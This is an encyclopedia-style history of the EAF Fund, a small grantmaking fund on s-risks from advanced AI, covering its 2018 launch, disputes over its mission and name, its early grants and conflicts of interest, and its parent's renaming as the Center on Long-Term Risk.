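# The EAF Fund and how it became the CLR Fund

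## Why the Effective Altruism Foundation started a fund in 2018

The CLR Fund is a small grantmaking fund for work on s-risks, risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, above all from advanced artificial intelligence. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a Swiss charity with an office in Berlin, started it in 2018 as the EAF Fund. It took its present name in 2020, when EAF's research arm became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). The fund still accepts applications, and by late November 2026 CLR's *CLR Fund* page listed 46 grants, most of them to individual researchers and students.

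The fund is part of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The movement took shape between 2009 and 2012, according to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*. Many of its members are longtermists. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, CLR's 2023 introduction, breaks longtermism into the claims that most of the beings people today could affect will live in the far future, and that people today can predictably make things better for them.

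Longtermists often work to prevent human extinction. People who worry about s-risks fear a different future, in which humanity or its machines survive and spread, and vast numbers of minds suffer as a result. The suffering could be a by-product, for instance if a civilisation used sentient minds to run enormous computations. A vengeful ruler or AI could cause it on purpose. It could also continue because nobody intervenes, as with the suffering of wild animals. DiGiovanni gives factory farming as the nearest precedent. The meat industry killed at least 10 billion land animals a year from 1970 on, and about 70 billion a year by 2020.

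### EAF before the fund

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) came out of GBS Switzerland, a Basel association that handed over its activities and money in November 2015, according to EAF's *ANBI Information*. Its charter covered poverty, animal suffering, international cooperation and future technologies, and its early work was about as broad. According to EAF's history of its projects, it built up effective altruism in Germany, Switzerland and Austria between 2012 and 2018, with a German website, conferences in Basel and Berlin, and support for local groups. It also ran a ballot initiative on Zurich's development aid and spun off an animal-advocacy think tank, Sentience Politics.

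EAF also raised a good deal of money for other charities. One of its projects, Raising for Effective Giving (REG), collected donations from professional poker players, mostly a few large gifts from high-stakes players. The EA Forum's *Raising for Effective Giving* entry lists four players, Liv Boeree, Igor Kurganov, Phil Gruissem and Stefan Huber, as its founders in 2014. EAF offered a regranting service as well. A donor in Germany, Switzerland or the Netherlands who wanted to support a foreign charity could give to EAF, deduct the gift from taxable income, and have EAF pass the money on.

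The Effective Altruism Foundation's review of its 2018 fundraising put the total from both projects at $9,968,506 and estimated that 56% of this would not have reached charities otherwise. Regranting contributed little to that 56%, and REG accounted for nearly all the rest. For regranting, EAF's model assumed that a donor who gave an amount A with a tax deduction, at a marginal tax rate t, would have given A × √(1 − t) without one. At the 33% rate that EAF assumed for Germany, this is 82% of the donation.

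EAF's research project was the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), which it founded in 2013 to study how best to reduce suffering in the long-term future. By the end of 2017, FRI had the largest share of the budget, a third of about 950,000 Swiss francs, and EAF described its vision as steering the future away from s-risks. Two observations in EAF's plans for 2018 help to explain why it started the fund. First, REG was so well established in poker that extra effort no longer raised much extra money, and attempts to copy it in e-sports and finance had failed. Second, FRI would become more of a network than an institute, as some of its researchers were about to leave for universities, where EAF hoped they would keep working on the same questions.

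A network of that kind needs money in places that EAF had no good way to fund. In a list of the year's mistakes in *Our plans for 2019*, Stefan Torges and Jonas Vollmer, EAF's two executive directors by the end of 2018, admitted that its fundraising was very poorly suited to the opportunities they now thought most valuable, which were individual scholars, research groups and little-known organisations. They thought EAF had been too slow to change course once it saw this. A fund avoids the problem because donors give to a pool and its managers look for the recipients.

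### The launch

Torges published the launch post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, on 28 November 2018. The fund had already made two grants, one to the research organisation Rethink Priorities and one to Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosophy student. In the post's current text, the Effective Altruism Foundation says the fund's mission is to improve the long-term future by funding work against "the worst s-risks" that advanced AI could cause.

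Torges sorted the work the fund might pay for into two tiers. The first consisted of decision theory, AI alignment (along with "fail-safe architectures"), macrostrategy and AI governance. Alignment means trying to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Macrostrategy is research into the largest questions about what to prioritize, where a single new consideration might overturn the whole ranking. For EAF, governance mainly meant establishing cooperative and cautious norms among the people who develop AI.

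Decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, can affect whether people suffer. Suppose two AI systems built by rival powers are bargaining over a resource, and one considers threatening to hurt people the other was built to protect. It has a reason to make the threat if the other system predictably gives in, but not if that system predictably refuses. If it makes the threat anyway, is refused, and carries it out, people suffer.

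A surrogate goal is meant to make failed bargaining much less harmful, so it is fail-safe in the sense EAF intended. The designers give the protecting system an additional goal that matters to nobody, such as keeping a certain metal ball intact, and have it respond to threats against the ball exactly as it would to threats against people. If the ball is also the easier target, a blackmailer will threaten the ball instead, and if the bargaining then breaks down, only the ball is lost. The scheme depends on the blackmailer believing in the surrogate goal, and on the protecting system becoming no easier to extort than before. Tobias Baumann had described the idea in *Using Surrogate Goals to Deflect Threats*, which Torges and Vollmer listed among EAF's notable publications of 2018.

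The second tier of priorities covered the theory and history of conflict, which might offer lessons for conflicts between AI systems. It also covered moral circle expansion, the effort to get people to extend moral concern to every being that can feel. EAF thought that most s-risks involve nonhuman minds, probably digital ones, so wider concern ought to help. It ranked moral circle expansion lower because it saw more direct ways to influence how AI develops.

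An early commenter asked whether these topics were particular to s-risks, since they seemed to apply to most worries about AI. Vollmer agreed that they applied more broadly. He said the fund would prefer to support researchers working on questions specific to s-risks within those areas, but their results might well help in other ways. The fund might even support established groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the mathematics of AI alignment. The fund was therefore distinguished more by its reasons for choosing grants than by the subjects it supported. When someone asked a similar question about EAF's research as a whole, the foundation answered that its work stood out for its philosophical focus, which in practice meant a focus on conflict involving AI systems.

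Three people, approved by EAF's board, would decide on grants by simple majority. Lukas Gloor set EAF's priorities and had developed the idea of "worst-case AI safety", safety work aimed at the worst failures first. Brian Tomasik had written at length on suffering, animals and AI, and had helped to found FRI, which he still advised. Vollmer, who had degrees in medicine and economics, was EAF's co-executive director. All three had roles at EAF, so although the fund had a separate purpose, EAF's own people decided its grants. To prevent the most direct conflict of interest, EAF ruled that the fund would never pay for EAF's own work.

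The managers also had no outside panel to judge proposals. Torges wrote that there was too little academic research on s-risks to find senior scholars who could judge a proposal by its expected impact, but that the managers would consult experts on narrower points where that helped. They expected to make grants at least every six months, mostly to individuals and small groups. They also expected to try prizes, calls for proposals, scholarships and teaching buy-outs, in which a grant pays for someone else to take over an academic's teaching.

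### Money, and the REG Fund

On 27 November 2018 the fund held $68,638, but EAF expected to be able to allocate between $400,000 and $1.5 million in the first year. Asked where the rest would come from, Vollmer named individual donors in the effective altruism community, poker professionals and perhaps some other large donors. EAF also said it would very strongly consider giving the fund any of its own reserves beyond 24 months of spending, but it then held only 18 months' worth, about $1.4 million, and was asking for $400,000 to reach 24.

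Until shortly before its launch, the fund was called the REG Fund because of its connection to the poker players. It kept that name in the Double Up Drive, a matching challenge that ran until 29 December. Dan Smith and several other professional players matched people's donations, and REG handled the administration. According to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019), the drive opened on 27 November with $940,000 for eight charities working on near-term causes such as malaria and animal welfare. During the drive, MIRI announced a separate match for long-term causes, in which Smith, Aaron Merchak, Matt Ashton and Stephen Chidwick would match up to $200,000 to MIRI and REG. Donors could therefore have gifts to the EAF Fund doubled under its old name.

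EAF also had to explain why donors should choose its fund over the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported work on the long-term future more generally. (EA Funds, which ran that fund, replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund in 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*.) Torges answered that the EAF Fund suited donors who cared particularly about the quality of the future and trusted the fund's managers or EAF. They might care about the future's quality because they gave great moral weight to suffering, were pessimistic about how the future would go, or thought that too few people worked on s-risks. Vollmer also advised the Long-Term Future Fund and expected to coordinate between the two funds.

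The argument did not require believing that the future will probably be bad. In *Donation Recommendations 2018*, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) said it considered very good futures about 100 times as likely as very bad ones. That ratio gives a donor who weighs suffering and happiness equally a strong reason to give elsewhere, unless s-risks are so neglected that additional work on them is much more productive. Torges and Vollmer thought the neglect of s-risks was a stronger reason to support EAF than pessimism about the future.

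In the same recommendations, EAF ranked donations to itself above donations to its new fund. Money given to EAF was more flexible, because EAF could move some of it into the fund, but the fund couldn't send money to EAF. EAF also thought the most pressing need was still research into how to reduce s-risks, which it did itself, rather than money for particular interventions. It made an exception for the matching challenge, because a doubled gift to the fund probably did more good than an unmatched gift to EAF. Together, these judgements imply that EAF valued a dollar in the fund at between 50 cents and a dollar in its own budget.

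That is a modest endorsement of one's own fund. It fits Torges and Vollmer's statement elsewhere that they did not know how many opportunities existed outside EAF for the kind of work they wanted, and would decide whether to expand once they had looked.

### The dispute over the mission

The fund's mission in the original post was to address "worst-case risks (s-risks) from artificial intelligence". One reader objected that this equated worst-case risks with s-risks, and quoted an example from FRI's explanation of s-risks. In that example, a future with 10^35 happy individuals and 10^25 unhappy ones would count as an s-risk, but the reader thought it looked like a pretty amazing outcome, not one to prevent.

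People could disagree so sharply because some look at the proportion of unhappy individuals and see something near utopia, while others look at the count and see a catastrophe without precedent. There is one unhappy individual for every ten billion happy ones, or less than one on a planet with Earth's present population. But the total, 10^25, is more than a quadrillion times the number of humans now alive.

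EAF wanted to favor approaches to AI whose failures would be "comparatively benign". The reader's sharper worry was that the managers might count human extinction as benign compared with a future like that one.

One of the managers conceded the first point and said EAF would change the text, which is why it says "the worst s-risks". The manager gave a qualified no to the second point. The manager personally held such a view, while Vollmer would side with the reader, but this would not affect grants because the managers wanted to avoid anything that was mildly good on some plausible moral views and very bad on others.

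Another reader then defended the old usage, arguing that a universe can be good on balance and still contain an outcome worth worrying about. The manager agreed and said that the method of prevention was what mattered. Nearly everyone would welcome a targeted fix that removed only the suffering, but few would want to prevent it by eliminating the whole future. The manager admitted that people can influence the far future only crudely, and that shifting some probability from s-risks towards extinction could be justified for futures that are terrible by almost anyone's standards, or for those that hold most of the expected suffering. The 10^35 case was probably not one of these. Donors had to trust the managers to show this restraint, because the launch terms contained no rule that would have stopped two of the three from taking a different position.

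The definition of "s-risk" changed too. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, the 2016 article by Althaus and Gloor that set out the case, had referred to "astronomical quantities of suffering". The Center on Long-Term Risk's version of the article, last edited in August 2019, defines s-risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering. The comparison includes only suffering that people can do something about.

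The new wording defined s-risks relative to expected future suffering, and when CLR posted it under the old launch post, a commenter raised a puzzle. If an event with probability p would add an enormous amount of suffering, D, the expected total already includes p × D, so the event happening would raise the expectation by only (1 − p) × D. At the commenter's figure of 99.9999999%, that is a billionth of D. On one reading of the definition, a near-certain catastrophe would therefore not be an s-risk. The commenter suggested comparing futures with and without the event instead, or measuring the event against the suffering expected from other causes.

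Even the last of these has the odd consequence that an event can stop being an s-risk although nothing about it has changed. Suppose an event would add 10 units of suffering and all other causes together are expected to add 5, so the event clearly qualifies. If people then raise their estimate of the chance of an unrelated disaster of a million units to one in a hundred, that disaster alone will account for 10,000 units of expected suffering from other causes, and the first event will no longer qualify. The commenter allowed that not everyone would find this objectionable.

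The redefinition did not settle the original complaint, because the revised article still gives 10^25 unhappy beings in a future with 10^35 happy ones as an example of an s-risk. The edit to the fund's mission mattered more for the fund, since it narrowed the aim to the worst cases, however broadly "s-risk" is defined.

### The dispute over the name

Another reader did not object to the mission but thought the name "EAF Fund" was unclear and suggested something like "suffering reduction fund". Vollmer replied that a name had to be short, and that people already got "Long-Term Future Fund" wrong. EAF had seriously considered "S-risk Fund" but decided against it because that name would make it harder to raise money from people who knew less about effective altruism, such as poker professionals, and because most people who understood s-risks would know that EAF worked on them anyway.

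The reader thought this made matters worse, and asked why donors who did not understand the fund's basic goal should give to it rather than to another fund. The reader suggested they might be giving because EAF happened to know a lot of poker players. Vollmer answered that EAF always told donors the fund was about reducing suffering in the long-term future. He added that the Long-Term Future Fund also rested partly on ideas its donors might not understand or accept, such as "astronomical waste", the idea that an enormous amount of value is lost if humanity never expands into the space available to it. Vollmer thought nobody should deceive donors into supporting something they would not want. But where donors had no informed opinion, for example on population ethics, he thought it was fine to fill in the details with a plausible view that a significant part of the community held.

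The reader accepted that EAF was not misleading anyone, but objected that each fund's managers want money for their own fund and so have little reason to give donors the best case for the others. In its review of 2018, the Effective Altruism Foundation concluded that s-risks from AI were "particularly ill-suited for fundraising outside of the EA community", which supports Vollmer's guess about how poker players would have received an "S-risk Fund". The finding also gives the reader's side some support, because it suggests that outsiders who did give might not have been giving for the sake of s-risks. Vollmer ended by saying that a new name could make sense once someone had a good idea for one. In 2020 the fund took the name of its parent organization, which mentions neither suffering nor AI.

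## The first grants, 2018 to January 2020

The fund made its first grant on 18 September 2018, ten weeks before EAF announced the fund to the public. Rethink Priorities received $26,000 for two surveys. The main one asked members of the effective altruism community about population ethics, which deals with how to value the lives of people who may never exist. People who think it very good to create happy people usually care more about preventing extinction, so the answers are relevant to how the community divides its money. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's grant list, the fund's managers thought that people with different values would cooperate more easily once they knew what the others valued, and doubted that anybody else would pay for the survey. The other survey, which they considered less valuable, was about attitudes towards reducing the suffering of wild animals.

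On 27 November the fund paid $27,450 to buy Daniel Kokotajlo, then a doctoral student in philosophy at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, out of teaching for a year. This would double his research hours, most of which he planned to spend on acausal trade, in which two agents that cannot communicate or affect each other still cooperate because each can work out how the other reasons. For example, an AI might do something that a similar AI in a distant galaxy would value, expecting the other AI to reason the same way and do the same in return. The managers wanted to know whether this is possible and, if so, what effective altruists should do differently. Only a handful of people had done scholarly work on the subject. In the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Launching the EAF Fund*, Torges added that Kokotajlo would collaborate with Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein, who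 also worked on decision theory.

### From $68,638 to $800,000

The EAF Fund held $68,638 at its launch. In July 2019, when it first invited public applications, it had about $800,000 to give away. The managers did not explain in the call for applications where the extra $730,000 or so had come from.

The most likely source of the increase is the Double Up Drive of December 2018, in which poker players matched gifts to the fund under its old name, the REG Fund. The drive grew far beyond its original budget. One player, Tom Crowley, had pledged half of his winnings from a tournament, won it, and added $1.127 million to the matching pool. The pool still ran out a day early, and Martin Crowley matched everything that came in on the last day. In its review of 2018, the Effective Altruism Foundation reported that the drive raised $5,437,174, half of it from the matchers. Donors to MIRI, the other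 long-term charity in the drive from the start, had $229,000 matched, for a total of about $458,000. A similar result for the fund would account for well over half of the increase, but MIRI gave no figure for gifts to REG, so the drive's role is probable but unconfirmed.

EAF's own reserves are a less likely source. They were below the 24-month threshold for passing on a surplus when the fund started, and by early November 2019 they had fallen to 15 months of spending, according to EAF's plans for 2020. Some of the money may also have come from the Open Philanthropy Project, a large American funder, which awarded EAF $1 million over two years for research, operations and grantmaking. EAF did not say in those plans how it would divide the money among these.

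### The first open round

Applicants had until 12 August 2019 to apply. The managers wanted to pay for scholarships, workshops and periods of self-study, for example for someone who knew EAF's research and wanted to learn about existing approaches to AI alignment. They cared more about attracting very able people than about enlarging the community. They also wanted to fund research, and the EAF Fund was much more specific about this than EAF had been at the launch.

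One of the topics was program games, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. This can make cooperation possible where it would otherwise fail. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But if both players submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against any other program, both programs cooperate. Neither player can then gain by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would defect. AI systems might be able to read one another's code like this. However, the managers pointed to a "credibility gap", meaning that a program may output "cooperate" while the agent that submitted it does something different. They wanted to know when that gap can be closed.

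Other topics also concerned threats and promises. The managers asked how new technology might change which commitments an agent can credibly make, and cited the game theory of ransomware as an example of existing work. They asked how people behave when they bargain with AI systems, which almost nobody had studied. They wanted more research on surrogate goals, because it was still unclear whether these would work, and on acausal trade, which might bring large gains but also expose the agents who practise it to new risks, including s-risks.

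The managers were very interested in applications for research on AI policy and strategy, but in most cases they advised against focusing it on s-risks because the field was too young. They could not yet say which projects they were likely to fund.

Anyone could apply, but the managers expected the round to suit people who already knew EAF's work and priorities. That was a small group; EAF sent its first research newsletter to about 70 researchers that same year.

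### How the managers chose

EAF reported six grants for 2019, worth $221,306 in total. The table also lists the two grants from 2018 and one from January 2020, which was the last before the fund changed its name.

| Recipient | Purpose | Paid | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | Surveys on population ethics and wild-animal suffering | September 2018 | $26,000 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Teaching buy-out, acausal trade | November 2018 | $27,450 |
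| Wild Animal Initiative | Long-term approach to wild-animal welfare | September 2019 | $39,200 |
| Jaime Sevilla | Model of when actions are time-sensitive | September 2019 | $12,147 |
| Riley Harris | Travel to summer schools and conferences | September 2019 | $5,000 |
| Arif Ahmed | Teaching buy-out, decision theory | October 2019 | $81,503 |
| Tobias Pulver | Master's degree, for a career in AI governance | October 2019 | $63,456 |
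| Modeling Cooperation team | Simulations of technology races | December 2019, July 2020 | $20,000 |
| Kaj Sotala | Multi-agent models of mind | January 2020 | $50,083 |

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes only four of the 2019 grants as part of the open round: those to the Wild Animal Initiative, Sevilla, Harris and the Modeling Cooperation team. These totaled $76,347, less than a tenth of the money available. Ahmed and Pulver received the remaining two thirds of the money granted that year.

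Arif Ahmed was a Reader in Philosophy at the University of Cambridge and had written a book on evidential decision theory. According to this theory, an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. According to its main rival, causal decision theory, the agent should choose the act that will bring about the best results. The two theories imply different choices in Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000 in a clear box, and has put $1 million in an opaque box only if it predicted that you would take the opaque box alone. You may take the opaque box or both boxes.

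If the predictor is right with probability p, people who take one box receive p × $1,000,000 on average, and people who take both receive (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. At 99% accuracy, these averages are $990,000 and $11,000, so the evidential theorist takes one box. The causal theorist replies that the $1,000,000 is already in the box or it isn't, so taking both always adds $1,000.

Two AI systems with the same design might face a choice with the same structure. If they play the prisoner's dilemma, each can expect the other to make the same choice. An evidential reasoner therefore cooperates, while a causal reasoner defects because its choice cannot influence the other's. The managers hoped that understanding such reasoning better would help make competition between advanced AI systems more cooperative. Ahmed's project was to spend a year researching evidential decision theory, including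 writing another academic book on it.

The managers admitted that they did not know whether work this philosophical would ever become applicable to AI safety. They funded Ahmed anyway because he had an excellent record, much of the existing work came from outside universities, and academic philosophers had not yet accepted non-causal theories as an established alternative. They also wanted practice in making grants to academics. His grant was the largest of the period.

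The Modeling Cooperation team received much less than the $75,000 it requested. Miles Tidmarsh, Vasily Kuznetsov, Paolo Bova and Jonas Emanuel Müller wanted to extend "Racing to the Precipice", a mathematical model of a race to build AI. In the model, teams that take fewer precautions move faster, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. The team wanted to study how rivals might cooperate to defuse such a race. It planned to use agent-based modelling, which means simulating many individual actors on a computer and observing what results from their behaviour.

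The managers consulted advisers inside and outside EAF. Many liked the general direction and thought the team competent, but one person who examined the project closely was tentatively negative and thought the team might need more research experience. Another doubted that people could yet learn anything useful about AI races from agent-based models. The managers had also noticed that the applicants kept asking for outside opinions but didn't seem to use criticism as productively as other grantees.

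The managers granted $20,000, a little over a quarter of the request, and encouraged the team to consider other lines of research. They saw the money mainly as an investment in the applicants' careers and learning. They were especially impressed by Müller, who had a successful career earning money to give away, was determined to understand the literature on AI strategy and s-risks, and was unusually alert to how such work can do accidental harm. Some managers thought their pessimism about the project might be mistaken. They also thought that even if the team ignored their advice, it might learn something valuable, and the risk of harm was low.

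The other open-round grants came with similar reservations:

- Sevilla wanted to model when an action has to be taken now and when it can wait. The managers did not consider this a priority for reducing s-risks, and might have refused if they hadn't been impressed by a draft paper of his on quantum computing and AI alignment.
- Harris, a master's student in Adelaide, was deciding whether to do a doctorate in economics. One manager was unsure whether he could quickly get up to speed with research on s-risks and produce outstanding work of his own.
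- The Wild Animal Initiative wanted to study whether improvements in wild animals' lives are achievable and would last. The managers thought that some of its expectations were too optimistic and that the subject lay outside the fund's main priorities, although it might increase concern about suffering. They agreed partly because the fund had so much money.

The managers were mostly funding people who might help reduce s-risks later. None of the four proposals had persuaded them that it would do much to reduce those risks directly.

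### The money left over

At launch, EAF forecast that the fund would grant at least $400,000 in the first year. The fund had enough money to do so, but its six grants in 2019 totaled little more than half that amount, and it still held $600,000 in mid-December. At that rate, the balance would have lasted more than two and a half years.

The Effective Altruism Foundation partly blamed this on a post it had been unable to fill. It had promised a dedicated grantmaking researcher in its plans for 2019, and in autumn 2018 it advertised for a research analyst and an operations analyst at the same time. The search took about 400 hours of staff time and drew 66 applications. The best candidates went through an intelligence test, work tests, interviews and a trial week. In November 2018 the foundation reported that it had made two offers and was convinced both people were excellent fits.

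One of them turned the offer down, and the other did not work out in the first few months. EAF later thought it might have been better to hire more slowly and understand the two roles better first. The research post may also have been especially hard to hire for. Among the operations candidates, performance in the first stage correlated with performance in the work test (0.57). Among the research candidates there was almost no correlation (−0.06), though only a few people had taken the test.

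An analyst could have looked for promising researchers and helped the managers check proposals. But a shortage of staff does not explain everything. The managers had time to examine the Modeling Cooperation proposal closely, and paying for all of it would have left about $545,000 in the fund, yet they held back $55,000. Their notes on the open round suggest that good proposals were also scarce, at least among people who would answer a public call. EAF did not say how many applications the managers had rejected, a number that would help show how much each shortage mattered.

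EAF now advised donors interested in the fund to support EAF itself, because the fund could not use much more money. The managers had expected to hold another round before the end of 2019, but EAF reported only one that year and planned at least one more for 2020. If its staff had time, they would also approach academics directly and work closely with individuals who could start valuable projects.

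### Grants to former colleagues

The fund still may not pay for its parent's own work, and its current terms exclude the Center on Long-Term Risk and "its affiliated projects". The rule does not exclude former staff or projects that have left. Sotala and Pulver, both former staff members, together received $113,539, about 35% of the money in the first nine grants. The Wild Animal Initiative was formed in January 2019 through a merger between another group and a largely independent project that EAF had housed.

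The Effective Altruism Foundation's general policy treats the interests of a person's friends, and of other organisations the person is involved with, as possible conflicts of interest. The board is responsible for identifying, disclosing and managing these conflicts, but the policy does not forbid every decision in which someone has one. The fund's managers disclosed the relevant connections in their published reasons for these grants.

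Pulver asked for 63,000 Swiss francs to study for a political science degree at ETH Zurich. He had left to go into AI governance because he thought it suited him better. Two of the three managers had worked with him. They said they had considered the conflict of interest carefully, were very confident in their judgement of him, and had the third manager's support, which they did not need under the fund's majority rule. They also said that grants within their existing network were particularly cost-effective to make, and that they were putting time into getting to know other candidates. In 2021 the fund paid Pulver another $1,941 for survey work during the degree.

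This argument has some merit, because people who have worked with an applicant for years know things that a stranger could hardly learn from a proposal, and a fund without an analyst had little time to investigate strangers. But familiarity can also distort judgement, as the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) knew. When it hired its analysts, it hid applicants' names from the people scoring their forms and tests, partly because opinions about people they already knew might affect the scores "in ways that would be very hard to account for". The managers mentioned no comparable safeguard when they defended Pulver's grant. Hiding the name would hardly have worked for a former colleague, but the managers could have left the decision to people who had never worked with him.

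The fund paid Sotala for research that his former employer might have paid him to do as a member of staff. He was studying the mind as a collection of interacting parts, and what this implies for cooperation, rationality and the nature of suffering. The managers argued that a grant was more suitable than a job because his research was outside the organisation's priorities. That explains why he was not on staff, but it is a weaker reason for supporting him from a fund devoted to s-risks, and the managers themselves thought his current work was only indirectly relevant to s-risks. They said they meant to support his research in general, not just that project, and pointed out that he had co-written an influential early paper on superintelligence and s-risks.

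## How EAF and its research institute became the Center on Long-Term Risk

The fund's present name resulted from a reorganisation of its parent, EAF, which began in 2018 when EAF started handing over its community work. EAF had taken the name Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus, or Effective Altruism Foundation, in order to coordinate the effective altruism community in the German-speaking countries. In 2018 it still published a guide to running local groups and held a retreat for them. By December, though, Torges and Vollmer were transferring this work to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), one of the movement's central organisations, to a support network called LEAN, and to the local groups. The handover did not go smoothly, and in August 2019 EAF realised it could have done more to support national coordination in Germany during it. EAF put extra resources into that for the rest of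 the year.

EAF was less sure what kind of organization to become. At the end of 2018 it still planned to be a network for researchers who worked elsewhere, but a year later it was building a research group in one place. In the meantime, Torges had studied what makes some research teams unusually innovative. EAF concluded from his study that it lacked research leadership and that its researchers should work physically closer together.

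### The move to London

In late 2019 EAF moved its headquarters from Berlin to Primrose Hill in London, where a team of six would share an office. It hoped to attract and keep staff more easily there, and to work with researchers in London and Oxford.

The move to London was expensive. In Berlin, EAF had free office space with a large German foundation. It budgeted $925,000 for the equivalent of 12 full-time staff in 2019, or about $77,000 each, and $994,000 for 7.4 in 2020, or about $134,000 each. Some of that increase would have happened anywhere, since a smaller team still needs accounts and a website, but EAF blamed rent and London's cost of living. It also admitted that it had sometimes explained the decision carelessly, so that people who opposed the move thought nobody had considered it properly.

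### The research agenda and its author

Torges and Vollmer had counted the lack of a published research agenda among EAF's mistakes of 2018. EAF had one by December 2019, titled *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. Its main author was Jesse Clifton, a doctoral student in statistics at North Carolina State University. "Transformative" AI usually means AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

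In the preface, Clifton distinguished s-risks arising from malevolence, accident and conflict, and argued that those from conflict are among the most important, tractable and neglected. He was especially worried about threats against altruistic values, such as a threat to cause suffering unless people who want to prevent it make concessions. He gave the Cold War as an example of how dangerous strategic threats have already been, and expected the possible damage to grow as AI becomes more powerful.

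Many of the agenda's questions follow from this. Will one AI system or group dominate, or will several have to bargain with each other? Will attack be easier than defence? Can AI systems make commitments that others believe, and can their designers arrange bargaining so that a breakdown does little harm? The agenda also proposed experiments with existing machine-learning systems, which can learn to play games where individual and common interests diverge. It proposed research on how human overseers would behave when AI systems negotiate, too.

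The fund's managers had already asked for research on several of these topics in July 2019, so the agenda mostly organised existing interests. EAF also listed topics that it considered very important but that did not fit the agenda, including hatred and sadism as causes of s-risks, legal rights for digital minds, and the risks of genetic enhancement. It described the combined list as a menu for researchers to choose from.

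Clifton joined EAF part-time in 2019 while working on his doctorate. In December EAF hoped he would become its lead researcher in mid-2020, and by March he was Research Director.

### Open Philanthropy's grant

The Open Philanthropy Project's $1 million grant helped fund this work. Good Ventures, the foundation that has funded most of Open Philanthropy's grants, dates the award to July 2019. The grant was spread over two years, with each year's share equal to about half of EAF's 2020 budget. It probably doesn't explain much of the fund's growth since its launch, because the fund had already grown by the time its managers invited applications on 6 July.

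EAF listed grantmaking among the purposes of the money, but Open Philanthropy named only "some aspects of its research and general operations". EAF's staff had reviewed Open Philanthropy's description before publication, so the difference is unlikely to be a simple mistake. Perhaps both sides counted the staff time spent choosing grants as operations. Neither said that any of the money would go into the fund.

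Open Philanthropy shared the aim of preventing suffering, but it thought that work so speculative and so focused on suffering could be counterproductive unless people communicated it carefully. It had therefore "felt ambivalent about EAF's work to date", although it liked some of EAF's projects without reservation. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar grantees to put more emphasis on goals that people with different values share.

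The fear behind this was probably close to the one a reader had raised about the fund's managers in 2018, that people who dread astronomical suffering might come to prefer extinction and that some might even act on that preference. EAF felt responsible for making sure that people who came to prioritize s-risks through its writings also shared its cooperative approach and its "commitment against violence".

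### The communication guidelines

Nick Beckstead, one of the two people who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, worked with EAF in 2019 on two sets of guidelines for writing about the long-term future. Beckstead's guidelines recommended that longtermists in general draw attention to beliefs and priorities that matter to people worried about s-risks, such as the possibility that humanity survives but its future is badly flawed. EAF's guidelines recommended that authors who focus on s-risks present pessimistic views with nuance, consider stressing moral uncertainty and cooperation, prefer practical questions where possible, and anticipate how readers might misunderstand or misrepresent them.

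A commenter on EAF's plans for 2020 thought this trade was lopsided. Almost every moral view implies that astronomical suffering is terrible, so a longtermist who weighs happiness and suffering equally gives up little by mentioning it. But EAF's guidelines encouraged authors who give suffering special weight to include some of the best arguments against their position and, if appropriate, to mention how widely effective altruists accept those arguments. The commenter suspected that EAF was weakening the case for its own values in return for grants.

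Vollmer replied that both sets called for much the same thing, representing one's own views honestly while acknowledging uncertainty and the arguments that matter to others. He also thought balanced arguments would persuade more people within effective altruism, and said that EAF's recent efforts to seek feedback had engaged the community much more than its earlier writing about suffering-focused ethics. The commenter accepted much of this and agreed that the arrangement might be fair, but still saw a difference in what each side was asked to do.

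The two requests seem unequal, because Beckstead asked longtermists to discuss a practical concern, while EAF asked its own authors to argue partly against their moral views. This is a real loss for an author who mainly wants to spread suffering-focused ethics, but it could be worthwhile for one who wants more researchers to work on s-risks, whatever those researchers' ethics. EAF had moved towards the second goal after several years of feedback from other effective altruists, so the grant was probably not the only cause of the change. Still, EAF expected the guidelines to make major funders more interested in s-risks, and it cited Open Philanthropy's grant as an example.

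EAF first sent its guidelines directly to the most active authors. After some people said the community should be able to see them, it decided in December 2019 to publish them, and conceded that it should have published them sooner and asked for feedback more systematically. It planned to reassess the arrangement at the end of 2020. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) wrote in *CLR's annual report 2021* that the reassessment had slipped into 2021. After talking to Open Philanthropy's staff, CLR extended its commitment to the guidelines until at least the end of 2022 and planned a more thorough review for that year. CLR also said in the report that it left much of its research unpublished because drawing attention to s-risks could itself be harmful. This was considerably more cautious than anything EAF had described in the guidelines.

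### A new name without "suffering"

On 6 March 2020 Vollmer announced on the EA Forum that FRI was now the Center on Long-Term Risk and that EAF would stop using its own brand. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) gave separate reasons for dropping each name.

The name "Foundational Research Institute" was confusing and sounded grandiose for such a small group, as outsiders had told the staff. It also suggested that the group mainly produced academic publications, but it also made grants, ran workshops and gave career advice. The name "Effective Altruism Foundation" described community work that EAF no longer did, and people easily confused it with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Both names were harder to keep now that EAF operated in London, because the word "institute" is protected in the United Kingdom and CEA was in the same country.

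Staff and community members collected more than 600 ideas for a replacement name and narrowed them down in stages. They wanted a name that academics would respect and that was descriptive and easy to understand, but would still fit if the organisation's priorities changed. The winning idea came from a brainstorming session of the core team.

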